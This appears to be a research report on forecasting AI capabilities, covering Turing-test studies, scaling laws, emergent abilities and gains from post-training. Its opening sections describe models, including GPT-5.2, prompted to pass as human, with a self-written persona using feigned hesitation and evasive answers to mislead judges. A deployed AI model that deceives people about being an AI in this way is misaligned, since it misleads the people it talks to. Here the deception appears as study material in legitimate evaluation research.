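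The researchers also changed the source of the persona prompt by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to propose one. The resulting persona was a Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone and aims to seem ordinary instead of intelligent or helpful. The prompt included advice to use small hesitations, forgotten details and occasional evasive answers, and to avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human contestant's answer.

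This bears on Bergen's doubt, reported by UC San Diego, about whether models can work out for themselves what would make them seem human. GPT-5.2 wrote usable instructions for seeming human when asked. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the models in the American study had to invent a character while playing it, without being asked to plan first. Matching the length of the answers also helped hide a clue that the judges could have used, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how much this mattered.

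Thirty-six judges completed the test. At the end, 17 had correctly identified the human, 16 had not, and three were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. Accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so the model passed under the rule the researchers had set beforehand.

With so few games, the model may still have been detectable. Leaving out the undecided judges, 17 of 33 were right, or about 52%, with a 95% range of roughly 34% to 69%. That range includes 64%, the rate at which judges caught GPT-4.5 when it had no persona. Even if judges were right 64% of the time, a study with 33 verdicts would fail to detect their advantage over chance about two times in three. The Finnish judges also did somewhat better than the American judges who faced GPT-5 (52% against 41%). The difference is in the direction the researchers had predicted, but chance could easily explain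 it. Their stated prediction failed, but Finnish may still be harder for a model than English.

*Cultural Competence in Context* set no time limit, and its games took 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions. Every participant was judging one game while answering questions in another. Judges in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test exchanged several times as many messages. The study is therefore evidence that a model can pass when judges have time to think, but it provides little evidence about long questioning.

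In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking a contestant was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. When people imitate other people in such games, language has usually been the best clue, because outsiders get the local style wrong. But GPT-5.2 got the style right, and the human contestants sometimes wrote standard Finnish. Judges did better when they asked about memories, tastes and routines. They may also have done better when they probed for known limits of language models, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

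The researchers were predicting the very near future, and the model already existed. They had access to it, had written the rules of the test, and knew the history of imitation games unusually well. Their prediction still failed because they did not know how well the model could imitate a Finn or how good Finnish judges would be at noticing.

### Judging written answers, and judging live

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, such as describing an image or estimating colors. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones. The human judges labeled AI-written conversation as AI-written only 47% of the time.

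In most of these tests, judges read a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask questions. The 47% is therefore a poor substitute for a Turing test result, because follow-up questions often expose a machine. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which judges questioned a human and a machine. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, but they did not always identify LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a later Meta model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled. This is perhaps the closest any result from these years comes to comparing older and newer models in live tests with the same rules. But it covers only two models, they come from different companies, and removing the safeguards may have helped the later one.

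In this study, simple automatic judges recognized AI responses better than people did. Most of the automatic judges were classifiers that the researchers had trained on labeled examples, whereas most of the human judges had received no training. A model may therefore pass with human judges even though a program can still detect it. If a future contest allowed judges to use such a program, the date of the first pass would change again.

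Zhang and colleagues also found that a system's ability to imitate people correlated very little with its scores on conventional measures of AI performance. A forecaster might therefore predict future benchmark scores accurately and still learn almost nothing about when a model will seem human. However, the 37 systems and six tasks were quite varied, and the correlation might be stronger among recent chat models in live conversation.

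### Why the scores do not form a trend

The table gives the share of games in which judges took the machine for the human. The criterion for the New Zealand test is the success rate of men imitating women.

| Test | Model | Prompt | Length | Pass criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, two-party | GPT-4 | Persona | 5 minutes | Comparison with 50% | 54% |
| Same, with students | GPT-4o | Persona | 5 minutes | Comparison with 50% | 77% |
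| Jones and Bergen, three-party | GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | Not significantly below 50% | 73%, passed |
| Same | GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | Same | 36%, failed with students only |
| Same | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | Same | 56%, passed |
| Same | LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | Same | 38%, failed with students only |
| Same | GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | Same | 21%, failed |
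| Same | ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | Same | 23%, failed |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | Same | 59%, passed |
| Same | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | Same | 56%, passed |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal style | No limit | About 57% | 3%, failed |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | ChatGPT 5.2 | Persona written by the model | No limit | Accuracy not significantly different from chance | 48% of decided games, passed |

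The scores of the models that had a persona, in order of release, are 54%, 3%, 77%, 56%, 73%, 59% and 48%, using the five-minute result for LLaMa. A straight line fitted to these seven scores rises, but it falls if GPT-4-Turbo's 3% is left out. Neither slope is meaningful, because the prompt, the judges, the length or the format changed between nearly every score and the next.

To fit a real trend, an experimenter would have to give the same test to perhaps five or six model generations, with the same prompts and similar judges. Nobody has done this. Jones and Bergen have come closest, but they changed the length of the game when they moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They had to change models because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and developers will keep withdrawing models that only they can run. Experimenters could include a model that anyone can download, such as LLaMa-3.1-405B, in every later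 test to see whether judges have become harder to fool.

Win rates can help to date the first pass, but even a longer series of them would be a poor guide to progress after it. Once a model wins half its games, people can't tell it from a human, and a higher score mainly reflects what judges expect humans to sound like. GPT-4.5's 73% does not mean that it was more humanlike than the human participants, and a better imitator of ordinary people might score lower, at about 50%.

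### What a failed test leaves open

LLaMa-3.1-405B had been available for eight months when Jones and Bergen reported that it could pass a three-party Turing test. During those months, the published evidence suggested that language models could not yet pass. Temtsin and colleagues first reported GPT-4-Turbo's failure in January 2025, and judges in earlier three-party tests had also identified the language models nearly every time. A careful reader of these results in early 2025 would have concluded that a pass in a three-party test was still some way off, even though a model that could do it was already available.

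A pass shows that a model has the ability under the rules of that test, but a failure shows only that the model, with that prompt, did not convince those judges. LLaMa won 26% of its games with students when it had no persona. If Jones and Bergen had run only those games, they would have recorded a clear failure for a model that passed with another prompt. GPT-4-Turbo may be a similar case. No one has tried it in a three-party test with a prompt that is known to work, so its one win in 37 does not settle whether a model of that generation could have passed.

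## From training compute to abilities: what scaling laws predict and what they miss

Past win rates show no trend that a forecaster could extend, but a developer can try to forecast from the planned training run. Engineers can predict the loss quite well from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Predicting the model's abilities from the loss is much harder, and most methods that work need models that can already do the task a little.

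### Predicting the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads in training. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training. The researchers chose E, A, B, α and β to fit their data.

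Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for this model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should increase the parameters and the text by about the same factor. With ten times the compute, each grows about 3.2 times, and the predicted loss becomes

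L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

For ten times the compute, the scaling law predicts only that the typical probability the model gives to the actual next token (the geometric mean) will rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. Neither number shows what the larger model could do that the smaller one could not.

The researchers tested their result by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

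Even predicting loss with a scaling law takes some care, though. Under an influential law from 2020, developers with ten times the compute were to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* later concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated that paper's constants from a partial reconstruction of its data, so the worked figures above are only approximate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that when it was fitted to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in compute.

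Badly run small experiments can also hide the law. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different numbers of settings for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 settings per model size they found no law, and with 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to find an accurate one. A large developer can run this kind of search more easily than most outsiders can.

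### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using its partial results, they predicted its final loss on a collection of the company's own computer code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and the amount of compute and published only a graph that shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

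The engineers also predicted part of the result on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. They estimated how often each model solved each problem over many attempts and averaged the logarithms of those rates, instead of using the usual score, which is the share of problems a model solves. Suppose one small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a slightly larger one solves it once in 300. Both will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, so the usual score shows no difference, but the logarithm shows clear progress.

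The method works only if the small models sometimes solve the problems, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, shown in the published graph, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended but published them only afterward.

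The report adds that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gives the example of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. One of these, called hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt contains several solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match its quality, such as a losing bet that had a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $5. The right answer is that the bet was worth taking, but a model may have learned from the examples to look only at the outcome.

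Larger models made this mistake more often, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did much better than the models before it.

### Jumps in ability and how tests are scored

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. As models grow, the score stays near chance and then rises steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities. In one example from the survey, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

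Someone who had seen only the two smaller models could have predicted the largest model's score in two reasonable ways. Assuming that the score would keep rising by the same number of points with every doubling in size gives a little over 30%, while assuming that the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers would keep rising at its earlier rate gives 99%. The actual score was far from both predictions. The comparison also included no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so some of the suddenness may come from the gap in sizes.

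Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the test. If an answer has n tokens, the model has a probability p of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is

pⁿ.

This assumes that the errors are independent. The table shows how the score changes for a short answer and for one of 30 tokens.

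| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Score with 5 tokens | Score with 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 74% |

A model that improves steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 seems to make fairly even progress on the short answers. On the long ones, it seems to fail until quite late and then suddenly gain the ability. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get none of a hundred questions right. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that arithmetic scores rose much more smoothly when they gave credit for partly correct answers or used more test questions.

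Berti and colleagues doubt that right-or-wrong scoring explains the jumps in ability. They point out that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite researchers who still found jumps after replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In those experiments, models of three sizes stayed near chance on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell to about the same level, and then began to do better.

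Later work described in the survey suggests that both sides may be partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on simple tasks, changing only the random numbers that training started from. Near the size where the jump occurs, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between, but the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one large model sees only one of these outcomes, so even a perfect forecast would sometimes give only the probability of success.

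Knowing that a smoother measure exists doesn't help much in dating a milestone, because the milestone is usually a threshold on the measure that jumps. The forecaster has to convert the smooth prediction back to that measure, and the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects a model to get 97% of tokens right and it gets 95%, the forecast is close. But on 30-token answers, if every token must be correct, the same forecast implies a score of 40%, while the model scores 21%.

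### Why wrong answers matter in multiple-choice tests

Predictions fail even for scores on multiple-choice tests, which should be easier to predict because the model only has to pick one short answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the point of failure by tracing how the score for each question is calculated, using five model families and twelve widely used tests.

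The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. This number is closely related to the loss and rises quite reliably with compute. On a test of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm back to a probability doesn't change how the models rank.

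The researchers next divide the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the answer choices. After this step, only 40% of the questions have a correlation above 0.75. The final step gives the model one point if the correct answer has the highest probability and none otherwise, which weakens the correlation again.

Suppose that on a four-option question, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. It is marked right because the correct answer has the highest probability. A larger model gives the correct answer 6% but one of the wrong answers 7%, perhaps because it has learned what kind of answer fits the question. It is marked wrong, although it is better at predicting the correct answer. To forecast the score, an engineer would have to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which the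 pretraining loss doesn't show.

A popular remedy is to replace right-or-wrong scoring with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities and so changes smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this did not restore the lost correlation, because calculating the Brier score still involves the step that brings in the wrong answers. Smoother scoring therefore does not always make abilities predictable. The researchers are more hopeful about fitting scaling laws to the wrong answers as well.

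### How many tasks follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often a model's abilities can be predicted from its loss in practice. They used data from an earlier study of 46 downstream tasks, which are tasks that people care about for their own sake, such as answering questions, as opposed to predicting text. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the others, the scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy to use or showed no trend.

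A different selection of tasks or models would give a figure other than 39%. The figure also counts only tasks that fit one simple type of curve. Some of the remaining 28 may follow a regular pattern that is harder to extend, such as a sudden rise between two flat stretches. But researchers use these tasks routinely, so an unusual choice of tests doesn't explain the failures.

The trends also changed when the researchers altered seemingly harmless details. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the common text came from C4. The order reversed when the common text was computer code. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study but a rise and fall in another, which used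 fewer answer choices and somewhat different models.

Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome these problems, and that they drew on only two existing projects, which could share some unknown bias. There is also evidence that loss measures ability well under narrower conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities when they had the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differed. A developer could use this to compare two designs, but not to predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has reached yet.

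### Skipping the loss

If errors build up between compute and loss and again between loss and score, it may be better to leave out the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments and models of up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed ratio of training text to model size, they related the share of correct answers, Q, directly to compute:

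−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjust Q so that guessing counts as zero.

This formula can make a regular process look like emergence. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 0.4% would then go to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive increases. The same rule applies throughout, but someone who saw only a few of these points might well call the rise from 6% to 50% a jump.

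The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve tests, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics problems. The direct method also predicted scores better than estimating the loss first and then the scores from it.

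These are good results, and they contradict the view that test scores are hopelessly unpredictable. But they depend on using only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't predict when a model that is still guessing will begin to improve. Extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is also modest compared with forecasting a model two generations away. All of the models came from the same team, which trained them in much the same way.

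In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) show how much the second kind of limit can matter. They tested conventional curves that predict scores from loss, using the true future loss so that mistakes in forecasting loss could not affect the results. The errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for new runs of familiar ones.

Hu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to do the forecasting. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a training run, together with the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens instead of the average loss, to predict scores for the rest of the run. On 66 tasks its average error was 2 points, compared with 3.6 for the conventional curves. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 78%. But the network needs scores from a run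 that has already started, so a company can't use it to forecast the abilities of a model it hasn't begun training.

### Predicting an ability that no model has yet

Prediction is hardest for a task on which every existing model still scores no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got an early signal by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models a little further on examples of one task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

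They used this pattern to predict the pretraining loss at which a model would begin to do the task without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, using different numbers of examples, and noted the pretraining loss at which each group began to beat chance. Then they extended the curve back toward the handful of examples that fit into an ordinary prompt. They could check the prediction because models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had already reached that point.

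On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. The method worked on a broad knowledge test and the school mathematics test with models that had used about a quarter of the necessary compute, but it needed about half for the tests of common sense and grammar.

The standard of 0.1 is rather loose for predicting a date. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained with around 10²² FLOP would need about five times as much compute to reduce its loss by 0.1. The formula was fitted to different models and text, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a prediction could meet the standard and still be wrong about compute by as much as the whole lead time. The researchers write that their results fall far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. However, OpenAI was predicting performance on a task that its small models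 could already do.

Snell and colleagues also made a real forecast. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because Meta did not train a model that large on the same data.

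Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks inside the model for an early sign that an ability will emerge. The ability is a simple kind of copying, in which the model predicts that a repeated sequence of tokens will continue as it did the first time. Researchers already knew that a model builds this ability partly from a simpler mechanism, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points, and recorded when the simpler mechanism formed in each.

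In the median run, the copying ability followed 975 training steps later, after about another 15% of the training. The models learned to copy in almost exactly the order in which they formed the mechanism (a rank correlation of 0.98). The loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already arriving. Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it. All 10 forecasts were right with a wider model, and 9 of 10 were right with a new language.

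The delay of 975 steps changed by more than a factor of two when Howe changed the learning rate or the amount of text per step. A proportional rule worked better. It predicted that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the mechanism had formed, and it was right for all 5 models in a further test. Howe also built a language in which the simpler mechanism is useful for other reasons, and trained 10 models that could never learn to copy. The original rule gave false alarms for all 10, while a stricter rule that also required some early copying gave none.

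Howe's careful work, done alone on one graphics card, shows that at least one sudden ability has warning signs that can be detected in advance. Howe does not claim that the method would work on the largest models. The forecast depends on knowing which mechanism develops before the ability, and for most abilities nobody knows this. The forecast also comes in the middle of training, when the developer has already paid for most of the run.

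### Applying these methods to conversation

To forecast a Turing test result in one of these ways, a developer would need scores for small models. OpenAI could forecast coding performance because a program could check many attempts quickly. In a three-party test, every attempt takes two people several minutes. Following Snell and colleagues' approach with ten versions of a model, five amounts of fine-tuning and 100 games for each combination would take 5,000 games, nearly five times as many as in Jones and Bergen's main study. Each of the fifty scores would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

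Weak models' Turing test scores would also be hard to interpret. When a small model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has really solved it. But ELIZA won partly because judges had mistaken ideas about AI, and GPT-4o without a persona won no more often. A forecaster with only these two results would have seen no progress between the 1960s and 2024. In a multiple-choice test, Krajewski and colleagues can measure the score for guessing and subtract it. In a Turing test, the score to subtract depends on who the judges are and what they expect a machine to sound like.

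The judge in a three-party test also makes a multiple-choice decision, between one machine and one human. The result depends on both, just as a model's multiple-choice accuracy in Schaeffer and colleagues' work depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Measuring the model alone is therefore not enough to predict the test result.

Loss on transcripts of people chatting with strangers could serve as a smooth measure. Engineers can measure it on a model of any size, and it would probably fall steadily with compute. But there seems to be no evidence that it predicts win rates, and it may not, because a single odd reply can reveal a machine while hardly changing an average over thousands of tokens. The win rate also depends on post-training and the persona prompt, which both come after engineers have measured the pretraining loss.

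Passing as human also takes several skills. The model has to write in a believable style, hide most of what it knows, keep its invented life story consistent and avoid falling for tricks. If it needs all of them in the same conversation, its win rate could stay low while each skill improves, much as the score for a 30-token answer can stay low while accuracy on each token improves. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less useful as an early signal when a task combines many skills. Howe's method would need a known internal mechanism that forms before the ability to pass as human, and nobody has identified one.

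A developer can still fine-tune a partly trained version of a model to chat and run some trial Turing tests on it. That would help predict how the finished model will do, but the developer would learn little about the next model.

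## How new training and prompting techniques change what a given scale can do

Engineers fit a scaling law to models trained in a particular way. When somebody finds a better way, the same training compute produces a more capable model, and a forecast that extended the old curve gives a date that is too late. Three techniques have had this effect since 2022. None required much additional training compute, so a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed all three.

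### Human ratings, written-out reasoning and o1

OpenAI had only pretrained GPT-3, so the model was good at continuing text but often failed to do what a user asked. A larger model might have done better, but in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed the training instead. They collected about 13,000 examples of people answering requests well and trained the model on them. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model further, using those predictions as a reward, and called the result InstructGPT.

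People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained a few solved examples. Judging by how well GPT-3 models of different sizes followed instructions, a forecaster in 2021 would have expected such answers only from a far larger model. But the improvement was narrower than these figures suggest, because the raters judged the same quality that the training had rewarded. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports little or no gain on many standard language tests.

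Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that changing the prompt could produce some of the gains of a larger model. They put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before it answered. On two sets of math word problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than enlarging it to 540 billion parameters did. The technique required no retraining, although it made answers up to ten times longer. Tests with ordinary prompts had therefore underestimated what an existing model could do. Experiments on small models would have given little sign of this improvement, because the technique usually helped larger models more.

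In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained to reason in this way using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a reward. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that such models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they started from. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of hard science questions. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that an early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors on programming problems, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o.

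Reasoning models also improve when they write more before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional "extended thinking" mode, in which it writes 10 to 20 times as much. Epoch AI attributes about half of the model's gain over the previous version to training and half to the longer thinking, assuming that the two versions differ only in their reasoning training. The same model can therefore pass or miss a capability threshold depending on how much computation the tester allows, so a forecast of a milestone should also state that amount.

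In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and used the trend up to September 2024, when o1 was released, to forecast the next year. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a new record that year was a reasoning model. The researchers had deliberately picked the worst moment to make the forecast, so a small miss is fairly encouraging. A trend in capability over time already includes the effects of past inventions, which a scaling law for a fixed recipe leaves out. Reasoning models may not be the whole cause of the miss, because the researchers also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, several months before o1.

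### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve quite different abilities. They asked how much additional training compute would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a new technique raises its score to p*. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to score p*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

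One of their examples is a program that picks the best of several solutions to a math problem. When people checked every step of the solutions used to train it, and not just the final answers, the score rose by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

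times as much training compute. The table gives some of their other estimates, with Epoch AI's figure for o1 added.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one group of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on math word problems | None | Up to 10 times |
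| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on math problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning training (o1) | About 9 on science questions | Probably under 20% | Depends on thinking time |

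A very high compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of about 3 if ten times the compute adds 20 points, but a gain of 100,000 if ten times the compute adds only 2. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on competition mathematics, and thought that some of their estimates were implausibly high. They also relied on published results, and the researchers who reported them may have picked tests that suited their technique. Davidson and colleagues call the InstructGPT figure overly optimistic.

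It is also unclear how much developers gain by combining techniques. Gains of 9 and 26 would multiply to 234 if they were independent, but both techniques may correct the same mistakes. Nobody can calculate the gain from a technique that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters can use the sizes of past surprises in the table to widen the range around a date, but not to predict when the next surprise will come.

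### Predicting the best score instead of the typical one

A forecaster might avoid some of these surprises by asking what the best post-training has achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried this. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who ran the imitation tests in *Nature Human Behaviour*.) They used scores for about 5,000 models that other people had post-trained in many different ways, and tested some 2,400 more themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

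attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the logarithm of the pretraining compute. The score starts near y₀, can rise by at most L, and rises more steeply when β is larger. The researchers fitted the curve so that 98% of models would fall on or below it. They avoided using the single best score at each level of compute because it may come from a model that somebody tuned to the test. One very small model in their data scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

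They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the curve had not moved, 98% of the later models should have fallen on or below it. On four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. This is a good result, but a 2-point error is larger than it may sound, because a share of 96% would put twice as many models above the curve as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute.

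The boundary for competition mathematics kept moving up, and the one for following instructions also moved up at first, but less. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that rise may come from training models of this size on more text, since the analysis did not hold compute constant. But mathematics and instruction following are also where post-training adds most to a pretrained model's score. On the general knowledge test, pretrained models were already close to the boundary, so better post-training had little room to raise it.

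These results support forecasting some scores from compute, at least over short periods. Each test covered only the next few months and compared models only within the range of compute the researchers had already seen. A company planning a much larger model would have to extend the curve beyond that range. The additional models, which include releases up to March 2026, provide a longer check. Nearly all of their scores still fell below the old boundaries, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This shows that the boundaries were not too low, but boundaries that were too high would also pass this check.

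Zhang and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that a new kind of training recipe or model design could raise the boundary without more compute. They would detect the change when too many new models scored above the boundary, and would then fit a new one, so a forecaster would learn about the change only after it had happened. The method also needs scores for many models, but researchers have given a three-party Turing test to only a handful.

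### How fast the required compute falls

Even when no single invention stands out, developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Researchers measure this progress by the yearly drop in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, but they measure different things.

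*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023, finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The paper measures only pretraining.

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale instead of the loss, so their estimate can include gains from post-training. They had to separate better techniques from greater compute, because the best models usually have more of both. They assumed that

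capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the techniques. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate depends heavily on k. With the LLaMA 2 models alone, the factor is 4, and with LLaMA 3.1 it is 20. The full range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

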